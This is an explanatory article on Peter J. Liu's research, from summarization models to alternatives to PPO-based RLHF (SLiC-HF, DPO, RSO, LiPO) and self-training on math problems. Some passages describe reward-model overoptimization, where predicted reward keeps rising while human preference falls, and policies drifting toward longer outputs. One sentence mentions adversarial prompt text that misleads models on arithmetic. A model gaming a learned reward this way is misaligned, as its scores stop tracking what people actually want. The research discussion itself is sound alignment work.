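# Peter J. Liu on alternatives to PPO-based RLHF, self-training and the detection of unreliable outputs

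## Who Peter J. Liu is and how RLHF with PPO works

Peter J. Liu is a machine learning researcher who worked at Google Brain and Google DeepMind on language models, neural networks that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies train chat assistants partly on human judgements of their answers, through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Early versions of RLHF depended on proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that needs a lot of computing resources and is hard to tune. Liu is best known in AI alignment for papers he co-wrote in 2023 and 2024 that proposed simpler ways to use the same judgements. He also co-wrote work on training models on their own checked answers and on detecting outputs that a reader should not trust. Nearly all of this is joint work, so the arguments are not Liu's alone.

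### From headlines to PEGASUS

According to his own page, *Peter J. Liu*, Liu was a graduate student of Radford Neal and Brendan Frey at the University of Toronto. His early public work at Google was on summarization. In August 2016 he and Xin Pan, both software engineers at Google Brain, released TextSum, code for writing news headlines. In *Text summarization with TensorFlow*, Liu and Pan (2016) distinguished extractive summarizers, which join together parts of a document, from abstractive ones, which can rephrase it. TextSum was an abstractive sequence-to-sequence network, meaning one that reads a piece of text and writes another, and it turned the first sentence of an article into a headline. From a sentence reporting 52.1 million litres of Australian wine exports in September, it produced "australian wine exports hit record high in september". Liu and Pan acknowledged that this task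 was easy, since a headline needs only the opening of an article. On harder datasets, where a good summary depends on the whole document, the same architecture did worse than other techniques they were already trying.

Networks of this kind also tended to garble names and figures and to repeat themselves. Abigail See, Liu and Christopher Manning addressed both faults in *Get To The Point* (2017), which Machine Learning Mastery's *Encoder-Decoder Deep Learning Models for Text Summarization* treats as a continuation of the TextSum work. At each step, their pointer-generator network splits its probability between writing a word from a fixed vocabulary and copying one from the article, so it can reproduce a rare surname correctly. A second mechanism tracks which parts of the article the network has already used and adds a penalty for reusing them.

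Liu, Saleh, Pot and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, treated a Wikipedia article as a summary of its sources, which contained far more text than networks of the time could process. An extractive stage selected the relevant passages, and an abstractive network generated the article from them. For the second stage, they replaced the usual encoder and decoder with a decoder alone, which processed the source and summary as one long sequence. OpenAI's researchers cited the paper for this design when they described the first GPT model later that year.

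Liu also co-authored T5 (2019), a project led by Colin Raffel that treated translation, classification, summarization and other language tasks as producing output text from input text. The team pretrained its models by deleting random short spans of text from web pages and training the models to fill them in. The largest model had 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, again including Liu, guessed in *PEGASUS* (2019) that pretraining would help summarization more if the pretraining task looked like summarization. Their method removes whole sentences from a document and trains the model to write them, as one passage, from what is left. The team used ROUGE, the field's standard measure of word overlap, to score each sentence against the rest of the document. They removed the top scorers, on the theory that a sentence sharing many words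 with its surroundings is probably a central one. In trials this beat removing random sentences or the opening sentences. Removing the opening sentences did decently on news, where the main points come first, but much worse on instructions and Reddit stories. The final model, with 568 million parameters, matched or beat the best published ROUGE scores on 12 datasets, including emails, patents and bills in the US Congress. On six of them it needed only 1,000 examples to pass the previous record.

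Outside this line of work, Liu co-wrote papers on predicting patients' outcomes from electronic health records and on reproducing the training instabilities of large models in small ones. The Hugging Face profile *Peter J Liu* also lists a paper on adversarial arithmetic showing that misleading text in a prompt could make strong language models get simple sums wrong. Liu's own page links to Twenty Labs without giving a role there. The company's job advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Founding Engineer*, describes it as an applied research lab in San Mateo, California, that builds AI agents for finance and has a founding team including people from Google DeepMind and Google Brain.

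### Why summarization led to human feedback

All the summarizers above learned by imitation, with training raising the probability of a human-written reference summary. This works well while the references are better than what the model writes. But researchers mostly took their references from the web, where people had written them for other purposes. The references in the popular CNN/DailyMail dataset are bullet points that the two publishers attached to their articles, and those in the Reddit dataset are "TL;DR" lines that posters added to their own stories.

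The PEGASUS results show how low a bar the reference summaries can be. Zhang and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to grade summaries from 1 to 5. On CNN/DailyMail, the references averaged 3.1, PEGASUS averaged 3.6, and a smaller network with no pretraining averaged 2.9. PEGASUS tied with the references on Reddit stories and on XSum, a set of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Training on more references did not clearly help either. In a second round on CNN/DailyMail, a model that had seen 1,000 examples scored 3.6 and one that had seen the full training set scored 3.3, against 3.2 for the references. Crowd ratings are noisy, so the gap between 3.6 and 3.3 may be due to chance. Still, a model that already writes as well as its references has little to gain from copying them more closely.

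ROUGE has the same ceiling, because no summary can score higher than the reference, however good it is. In its simplest version, precision is the share of the summary's words that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the summary, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two. Liu and Pan's post gives a small example. Their extractive summary reads "Alice and Bob visit the zoo. saw a flock of birds." Their abstractive one reads "Alice and Bob visited the zoo and saw animals and birds." Suppose the clumsy extractive version were the reference. Each text has 11 words and they share seven, so the better summary scores 7/11, or about 0.64, while a verbatim copy of the clumsy one scores a perfect 1. Zhang and colleagues wrote that ROUGE over-penalizes rephrasing and doesn't measure linguistic quality, and they found that even their low-scoring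 summaries were often good.

Reinforcement learning offered a way to go beyond imitation because it needs only a score for what the model writes. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) describes the summarizer as the agent and each new token as an action, with a reward that researchers can design around whatever they care about, such as factual consistency. Some earlier systems used ROUGE as the reward, which again limits the model to matching the reference summaries. The reward can instead come from asking people which summary they prefer, as Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI did with Reddit posts in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020). Their evaluators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained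 model ten times as large.

### From example answers to a reward model

RLHF begins with imitation all the same. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a pretrained model and a set of prompts with example answers, and raises the probability that the model gives to each example. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, that probability, as a logarithm, is

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

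where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The letter $\pi$ denotes the policy, which is just the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The result of this stage is the SFT model, $\pi_{\text{sft}}$.

The next step is to collect preference pairs. The SFT model (or a mix of models) writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one, denoted $y^+$. The other is $y^-$. People find comparing answers easier than writing a good one from scratch, and they compare more consistently than they grade. Two annotators may disagree about whether a summary deserves a 3 or a 4 and still agree about which of two summaries is better. However, the label does not record how much better the preferred answer is.

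Annotators cannot judge every answer the model will write during training, so a reward model stands in for them. It is usually a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and gives a single number, $r(x, y)$. Training minimizes, over all the preference pairs, the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

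The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so its output can serve as the predicted probability that a person prefers $y^+$. If the two scores are equal, the prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If $y^+$ is two points ahead, the prediction is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If $y^+$ is two points behind, the loss is 2.13, and training corrects the reward model more strongly.

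This is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a fixed quality on a single scale, so it cannot represent circular preferences or annotators who want different things. The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change it, so a raw score of 3 on one prompt and 5 on another are not really comparable.

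### The objective, and what PPO does with it

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move is to train the policy to score as high as possible. RLHF adds one term to that. For each prompt $x$, it seeks the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{sft}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over the prompts. The first term is the expected reward: the average score of answers $y$ drawn from the policy. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the policy and the SFT model agree, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the SFT model would rarely write. The positive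 number $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between the two terms.

The KL term is there because the reward model only approximates human preferences. Most of its training pairs came from the SFT model or a similar model, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by optimizing policies more and more strongly against one reward model. The predicted reward kept rising, but human preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell.

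The objective is awkward to optimize because sampling tokens is a discrete step, so there is no gradient to pass back from the score through the text to the policy. The score also arrives only once the answer is complete, with no indication of which tokens earned it. PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2017 for general reinforcement learning, handles this with a loop involving four models:

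1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The SFT model supplies its own probability for each token, and the algorithm subtracts $\beta$ times the log-probability difference at that token as the KL penalty.
3. The value model estimates, from each unfinished answer, how much reward is still to come. Comparing these estimates with the reward that did come gives each token an advantage $A_t$, which is positive if things went better than expected after that token and negative if they went worse.
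4. The algorithm updates the policy, making tokens with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and updates the value model to predict better. Then the loop starts again with fresh answers.

The word "proximal" refers to a limit on step 4. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. PPO maximizes the average of

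$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where "clip" forces $\rho_t$ into the given range and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Once a token with positive advantage has become 20% more likely, pushing it further earns nothing until the next round. This keeps one lucky batch from wrecking the policy, and it is a separate safeguard from the KL penalty: clipping limits the movement within each round, the penalty limits the total distance from the SFT model. Only the policy and the value model change during all this, but the other two have to be available as well, which is where much of PPO's cost comes from.

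### The exact solution

The objective has an exact solution, which does not depend on PPO at all:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big).$$

In words, take the SFT model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the maximum, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective. After some rearranging it becomes

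$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The second term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

To see what $\beta$ does, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, to which the SFT model gives probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With $\beta = 10$, the probability of the higher-scoring answer rises only to 0.22. With $\beta = 1$ it rises to 0.40, and with $\beta = 0.25$ to 0.93. An answer to which the SFT model gives zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward, so in this idealized case RLHF only changes the probabilities of answers the SFT model could already produce.

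For a real language model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible text. PPO never needs it, since it works only with samples and their scores. It also drops out whenever one compares two answers to the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y_2 \mid x)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

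The same ratio shows how much reward errors matter. If the reward model overrates one answer by one point, the odds of that answer against any other rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

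## SLiC-HF: learning from human preferences without PPO

The alternative to PPO that Liu helped develop began as a fix for imitation training that used no human judgements. A summarization dataset usually has one reference summary per document, so fine-tuning never compares two plausible summaries, and the model's probabilities are a poor guide to which is better. For example, searching harder for the most probable summary eventually produced worse ones.

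To fix this, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) added a training stage called sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*. The SFT model writes several candidates for each training document, a similarity measure ranks them against the reference, and further training gives the more similar candidates a higher sequence likelihood. Of the four losses they tried, the best one compares two candidates and considers only which is closer to the reference, not by how much. It raised average ROUGE by 4.3%, against roughly 3.5% for the others. After calibration, a wider search improved the summaries, and a model with 2 billion parameters matched or beat the best published results on eight datasets. A weak reference still limited the model, because candidates were ranked by their similarity to it.

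### The SLiC-HF loss

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, kept the two-candidate loss and let human preference decide which candidate counts as better (HF stands for human feedback). For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$, a rejected answer $y^-$ and a reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$, training minimizes

$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - \log P(y^+ \mid x) + \log P(y^- \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log P(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x),$$

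where $P$ is the probability under the policy. The "max" part is the ranking loss. It is zero once the log-probability of the preferred answer is at least $\delta$ above that of the rejected one, and below that it grows in step with the shortfall.

The experiments use a margin of $\delta = 1$. If the preferred answer has a log-probability of -42 and the rejected one -41.5, the policy ranks them in the wrong order and the ranking loss is 1 + 42 - 41.5 = 1.5. If training then raises the preferred answer to -40 and leaves the rejected one unchanged, the gap becomes 1.5, which exceeds the margin, so the loss is 0 and the pair has no further effect.

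The ranking loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities. Values of -60 and -62 would also give a loss of 0, although the policy has become far less likely to write either answer. The $\lambda$ term counters this by keeping the probability of a decent reference answer from falling. It serves roughly the same purpose as PPO's KL penalty, but doesn't require a second copy of the SFT model in memory. The reference can be a human-written summary or the best of the model's own samples. Both choices gave nearly the same results, so the method can also work without human-written references.

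### Where the pairs come from

The human data were 64,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected for their Reddit summarizers. The simplest option is to train directly on those pairs. This needs no judge or sampling and is about as easy to run as fine-tuning. However, other models wrote the summaries, so they may be quite unlike anything the policy would write.

In the sampled version, the SFT model writes eight summaries of each post, and a second model, trained on the human comparisons, ranks them. Zhao and colleagues built two versions of this second model from an 11-billion-parameter T5. The reward model takes one summary and outputs "Good" or "Bad", and the probability of "Good" serves as the score. The ranking model takes two summaries and outputs "A" or "B". It ranks the eight in a knockout tournament, and each of the seven matches supplies a training pair. On held-out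 human comparisons, the ranking model matched the human choice 73.23% of the time and the reward model 71.34%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that, because people made these judgements by comparing summaries, turning them into scores for single summaries adds noise.

### Results on Reddit posts

The table gives results for a policy with 770 million parameters. The ranker win rate is the share of posts on which the ranking model picks the policy's summary over the human-written reference.

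| Training | Average words | Ranker win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| More SFT on the summaries people preferred | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| More SFT on the best of eight samples, by ranking model | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF on human pairs directly | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF on eight samples, by reward model | 38.4 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF on eight samples, by ranking model | 38.0 | 86.21% |

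The increase from 65.43% to 86.21% is probably the most informative one. Both systems drew eight samples per post and used the same judge, but the extra SFT trained only on the winning samples, while SLiC-HF also used the losing ones as negative examples.

The direct version did not train stably. Its ranking loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the unfamiliar summaries in the human data were the cause. The labels may also have contributed, since plain fine-tuning on the preferred summaries had already lengthened the output from 23.6 words to 31.2. The 82.92% comes from a checkpoint they selected with the ranking model, when the lengthening was still moderate, so the direct version also relied on that model.

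The ranker win rate is biased toward the sampled version, because the same ranking model chose the training pairs and graded the result. But human raters also preferred SLiC-HF. On 100 posts, crowd workers compared the reference with summaries from SFT, extra SFT and SLiC-HF, shown unlabeled and in random order. They chose SLiC-HF as the best in 73% of cases, the reference in 13%, and each of the others in 5%. SLiC-HF also beat the SFT model among summaries of similar length. Using an 11-billion-parameter policy raised the ranker win rate to 96.10%, while drawing 64 samples per post instead of eight barely changed it.

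### How good is the evidence against PPO?

Zhao and colleagues did not run PPO themselves, because they considered it hard to implement and tune correctly. Instead, they asked crowd workers to compare SLiC-HF's summaries with those Stiennon and colleagues had published from a 6-billion-parameter PPO model. The workers preferred SLiC-HF's summaries by 66% to 34%.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The SLiC-HF summaries were longer, at 36.9 words against 33.0, and the win rates were similar after controlling for length. The judge was also 14 times the size of the policy and nearly twice the size of OpenAI's reward model, although its accuracy was about the same. With the reward model as judge, the result was only 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant. The SLiC-HF SFT model had beaten OpenAI's SFT model by the same margin before any preference training. The clear win appeared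 only with the ranking model, so nothing here indicates that the SLiC loss is better than PPO. The experiment does support the more modest claim that a much simpler procedure, with a policy about an eighth of the size, did about as well on this task.

The efficiency argument is stronger. PPO as Stiennon and colleagues ran it keeps four models of equal size in memory during training, whereas SLiC-HF keeps only the policy, so the weights take a quarter of the memory. Both procedures sample roughly a million summaries. PPO samples them in batches of 512 and must update the policy between batches, while SLiC-HF samples them all from the fixed SFT model before training starts, so both the sampling and the judge's scoring can run in parallel. With no sampling inside the training loop, a training step takes about as long as in ordinary fine-tuning. These comparisons are based on counts of models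 and operations, not timings, and they leave out the compute needed to train and run an 11-billion-parameter judge beforehand.

### DPO, and what the two losses have in common

Later in the same month, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with the judge altogether. Their starting point was the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which they rearranged to give the reward in terms of the best policy:

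$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

In the Bradley-Terry loss $Z(x)$ cancels, and putting the trainable policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the reward model's loss, with scores computed from the policy itself. An answer's implied reward is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the SFT model. Training needs only the preference pairs and the SFT model's probabilities for them, which one can compute in advance.

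Rafailov and colleagues did run PPO, on the same SFT model and Reddit task. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the references about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. Human raters preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of direct comparisons.

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Tianqi Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which Peter J. Liu co-wrote, showed that SLiC and DPO are closely related. Both train a classifier that predicts, from the policy's log-probabilities, which answer in a pair people preferred. DPO uses the logistic loss, which makes it a logistic regression. SLiC uses the hinge loss, as do support vector machines (classifiers that look for a boundary with a margin on either side). The hinge loss pushes the two answers' scores apart with constant force until the gap between them reaches the margin, then stops. The logistic loss pushes less as the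 gap grows but never stops.

The match with a support vector machine is close but not exact, because SLiC also has the reference term and ranks its samples by tournament. Unlike DPO, SLiC doesn't divide by the SFT model's probabilities, so its ranking loss depends on the policy's current probabilities rather than on how far training has moved them. In the earlier pair, the policy gives the preferred answer a log-probability of -42 and the rejected one -41.5. If the SFT model had given them -43 and -41, training would have raised the preferred answer by 1 and lowered the rejected one by 0.5, for a normalized difference of +1.5. SLiC's ranking loss would still be 1.5, because the policy still gives the rejected answer the higher probability. A hinge loss on the normalized difference, with the same margin of 1, would already be 0, and DPO's loss with $\beta = 1$ would have dropped from 0.69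 at the start of training to 0.20.

The source of the preference pairs matters more than the shape of the loss. Tianqi Liu and colleagues trained on the human Reddit pairs directly and had a large language model, PaLM 2-L, compare the output with the references. DPO won 67.7% of the time, the normalized hinge loss 66.6% and SLiC's unnormalized hinge loss 60.5%. When the pairs came from the SFT model, the win rates were much closer, at 69.0%, 68.5% and 67.3%. These runs left out SLiC's reference term, which they had found made no significant difference. Length is one plausible reason for the gap. A text's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so long answers tend to start with low values, and the unnormalized loss pushes hardest on pairs in which the better answer is longer.

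### Why DPO spread and SLiC-HF did not

Nathan Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that SLiC-HF came out before DPO but did not catch on, "due to a combination of luck and effectiveness". DPO also had some practical advantages. It works on a public preference dataset with a few lines of code, while the best version of SLiC-HF needs a trained judge and a round of sampling, and the version without them kept writing longer summaries. In *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, a late 2023 post in the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert attributed DPO's popularity to its ease of implementation and wrote that the comparisons with PPO up to then were inconclusive.

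DPO also took time to succeed. Researchers only found suitable data and settings, in particular very low learning rates, in the autumn of 2023. The open models Zephyr-β and Tülu 2 then showed that it worked, and developers later used it or its variants in Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B.

### Later comparisons with PPO and online methods

The SLiC-HF and DPO papers both included comparisons with PPO when few people outside the large laboratories could run it well. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tuned PPO properly in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. On a dialogue task, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. On competition programming, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the SFT model 15.2%, and DPO none. DPO's score was partly due to its data, because it trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, while PPO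 generated its own programs and was rewarded when they passed the tests. But a version of DPO that trained on its own programs, labelled by the same tests, still solved only 3.2%.

Their PPO runs also support the complaint that motivated SLiC-HF. On another programming benchmark, the SFT model had a success rate of 38.6% on introductory problems, and PPO with a small batch size lowered it to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages, enlarging the batch and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. Without these changes, a team could easily have concluded that PPO does not work.

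Xu and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that DPO can shift probability to answers the data don't support. Suppose there are three possible answers, the SFT model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero, and the data contain a single pair, in which the first beats the second. A policy that gives the first answer 0.1, the second 0 and the third 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, because the loss involves only the two answers in the pair and doesn't constrain where the rest of the probability goes. PPO could not end up with this policy, because its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes. SLiC's ranking loss has the same weakness, although its reference term should help somewhat.

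In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind also found a clear advantage for online methods. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain it alone. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two answers is preferable, but worse at writing good answers. If that holds generally, a drawback of treating preference learning as classification is that a policy can learn to judge pairs well without learning to write equally well.

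Work from 2026 mostly supports this, with qualifications. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school maths problems using shared code for all methods. At 1.5 billion parameters, an online method reached 58.0% and DPO 49.1%. The online method was a form of GRPO, which replaces PPO's value model with comparisons between several answers to the same prompt. At 0.5 billion parameters it scored slightly below DPO, and on a harder maths benchmark all the methods scored within about half a point of each other. Li had no online runs above 1.5 billion parameters, so it is unclear from this study whether the advantage lasts in larger models. The evidence on loss functions is stronger. None of the other 19 offline losses beat DPO by a statistically significant margin, and a normalized hinge loss scored 49.87% to DPO's 49.76%. Maths problems have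 checkable answers, so these results may not fully apply to human preferences between summaries.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) gives a practical example of the problem with unseen answers. The model had to produce audio settings in a fixed format. After DPO training with a low KL weight, it broke the format. GRPO kept the model to the format every time, even with no KL penalty, because any malformed output it sampled immediately received a negative reward.

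Developers still use offline methods, though more often as one stage among several. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3, all from 2025, as models whose training included DPO or a close variant. Lambert thinks DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories now have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models.

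One of the newest results favours SLiC-HF's use of a separate preference model, which DPO dropped. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Wenbo Zhang (2026) asked why DPO works better when it runs in rounds, with fresh answers and new labels each time. In controlled experiments, a key factor was the separate preference model that supplies the labels. Zhang then built an offline method that trains such a model first and passes its predicted probabilities to the policy.

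## RSO and ReST-EM: training on selected samples from the model

RSO (statistical rejection sampling optimization) uses a separate preference model to help decide which answers go into the preference pairs. Tianqi Liu, Peter J. Liu and five colleagues at Google introduced the method in September 2023, in the same paper that showed how closely SLiC and DPO are related.

### Which answers to compare

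DPO estimates $\pi^*$, the best policy for the RLHF objective, from preference pairs. In principle the pairs can come from anywhere, because the Bradley-Terry formula should hold for any two answers, but a finite dataset only constrains the policy around the answers it contains. Suppose every pair compares a rambling summary with an incoherent one. Training will teach the policy to avoid incoherence, but the pairs don't show which of two good summaries is better, and that choice matters more as the policy improves.

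Tianqi Liu and colleagues therefore argue that the pairs should come from $\pi^*$. DPO's human preference pairs usually come from a mix of other models, and SLiC-HF's come from the SFT model. Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly, since it is the policy that training is supposed to produce.

RSO approximates it with rejection sampling, an old statistical technique for drawing from one distribution by filtering draws from another. Here one draws answers from the SFT model and keeps each with a probability proportional to $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)$. By the exact solution of the RLHF objective, this ratio is $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$. If the highest-scoring answer always passes, $Z(x)$ cancels and the probability of keeping an answer is

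$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right).$$

The procedure, which Tianqi Liu and colleagues also give as a short Python program, goes as follows:

1. The SFT model writes 64 answers to a prompt.
2. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model compares each answer with a baseline, which is a random answer from the SFT model. If an answer has a predicted probability $p$ of beating the baseline, its score is $\log(p/(1-p))$.
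3. The algorithm goes through the answers and keeps each with the probability above, taking $r_{\max}$ to be the highest score among the answers still available. If it has fewer than eight at the end of a pass, it sets the kept ones aside, recalculates $r_{\max}$ and goes through the rest again.
4. The eight answers form four pairs, and the ranking model labels the better answer in each.
5. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss or the normalized hinge loss.

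Suppose the best answer scores 2.0 and two others score 1.5 and 0.5, giving them 88%, 82% and 62% chances of beating the baseline. With $\beta = 0.5$, the algorithm selects them on the first pass with probabilities 1, 0.37 and 0.05. With $\beta = 5$, the probabilities are 1, 0.90 and 0.74, so the selection barely differs from plain sampling. If the first pass at $\beta = 0.5$ selects only the top answer, that answer leaves the pool, $r_{\max}$ drops to 1.5, and the weakest answer's probability of being selected rises to 0.14.

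So $\beta$ expresses how far one trusts the ranking model. As it approaches zero, the algorithm keeps only the top scorer on each pass and ends up with the eight best answers out of 64. Language model researchers usually mean this kind of selection when they write "rejection sampling". Manning's *Rejection Sampling*, a textbook chapter, describes it as very widely used but poorly documented. Tianqi Liu and colleagues object that keeping only the top scorers relies too much on the reward model. They tried $\beta$ at 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on Reddit summaries, and 0.5 gave the best results even when the ranking model itself was the judge.

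The eight answers are only roughly a sample from $\pi^*$. The mathematical guarantee applies as the number of candidates goes to infinity, and 64 candidates will rarely include an answer that the SFT model writes once in a million attempts. The experiments also set $\beta$ to 0.5 in the sampling but set the corresponding constant in the DPO loss to 0.05. Taken literally, these values give very different targets, because an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 7 under the first and by nearly 500 million under the second. It is probably safer to think of RSO as a way to get better pairs from the SFT model than as a way to sample from the loss's target policy.

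### What the selection adds

The main experiments trained a 770-million-parameter policy on the Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and on a public set of conversations between people and Anthropic's AI assistants. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L chose the policy's output over the reference.

| Method | TL;DR | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on human pairs | 67.72% | 24.01% |
| SLiC on SFT samples | 67.34% | 30.66% |
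| DPO loss on SFT samples | 69.02% | 39.56% |
| RSO with the DPO loss | 71.86% | 40.98% |

RSO scores highest in both columns, but on dialogue most of its advantage over DPO comes from replacing the human pairs with ordinary SFT samples labelled by the ranking model. That change gained 15.6 points, and rejection sampling added 1.4. On TL;DR, the same change gained 1.3 points and rejection sampling added 2.8. For an 11-billion-parameter policy, rejection sampling added 0.4 points on TL;DR and 3.5 on dialogue. Letting the model write its own pairs clearly helps on dialogue, while filtering them has a smaller benefit that varies from case to case.

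A knockout tournament among all 64 SFT samples, without the filtering, reached 71.08% on TL;DR. That is hard to distinguish from RSO's 71.86%, since a later experiment with a similar judge had a margin of error of about one point. However, RSO used four training pairs per prompt instead of 63. Tianqi Liu and colleagues report that RSO's sampling and ranking took less than 10% of total training time.

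Human raters saw a larger difference. They were shown three unlabelled summaries of each post and chose RSO's as the best in 48% of cases, the one from DPO on human pairs in 21%, and the one from the DPO loss on SFT samples in 10%. On dialogue the figures were 31%, 15% and 22%. On TL;DR, the raters agreed with PaLM 2-L that RSO was best but ranked the other two in the opposite order. As with SLiC-HF, there was no PPO run. Tianqi Liu and colleagues wrote that they lacked the expertise for it and relied on DPO's published comparison.

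*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024), the next paper from largely the same group, uses information that is lost when answers are compared only in pairs. It trains on a ranked list of eight answers, each labelled with its average predicted chance of beating the others. DPO uses only the order of the labels, so it treats three answers labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as three labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The LiPO-λ loss is DPO's loss over all pairs in the list, with more weight on pairs whose labels differ more and whose answers are further apart in the policy's current ranking. If the policy ranks both lists the same way, the pair formed by the top and bottom answers gets about 50 times as much weight in the first list as in the second. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, LiPO-λ beat DPO on the same lists by 47.9% to 44.8% on dialogue, but by only 68.3% to 67.1% on TL;DR, where the margins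 of error overlap. Human raters preferred LiPO-λ on both tasks. LiPO is also an offline method, since the lists all came from the SFT model before training.

### When answers can be checked

All these methods use a model's prediction of human preferences to decide which samples are good. Mathematics and programming allow a better check, since a script can compare a final answer with the known one or run a program against tests. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems*, measured the potential gain in mathematics. Yixin Liu of Yale led the project as an intern at Google DeepMind. Peter J. Liu is the last of five authors and one of two contacts, which suggests that he had a supervising role.

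On MATH, a dataset of high school competition problems, PaLM 2-L solved 33.4% of the test problems with its single most likely solution. When it generated 64 solutions per problem, at least one was correct for 79.4% of the problems. The model could evidently produce many correct solutions but couldn't identify them. Majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among the 64, reached 47.6%, and fine-tuning on worked solutions raised that to 55.2%.

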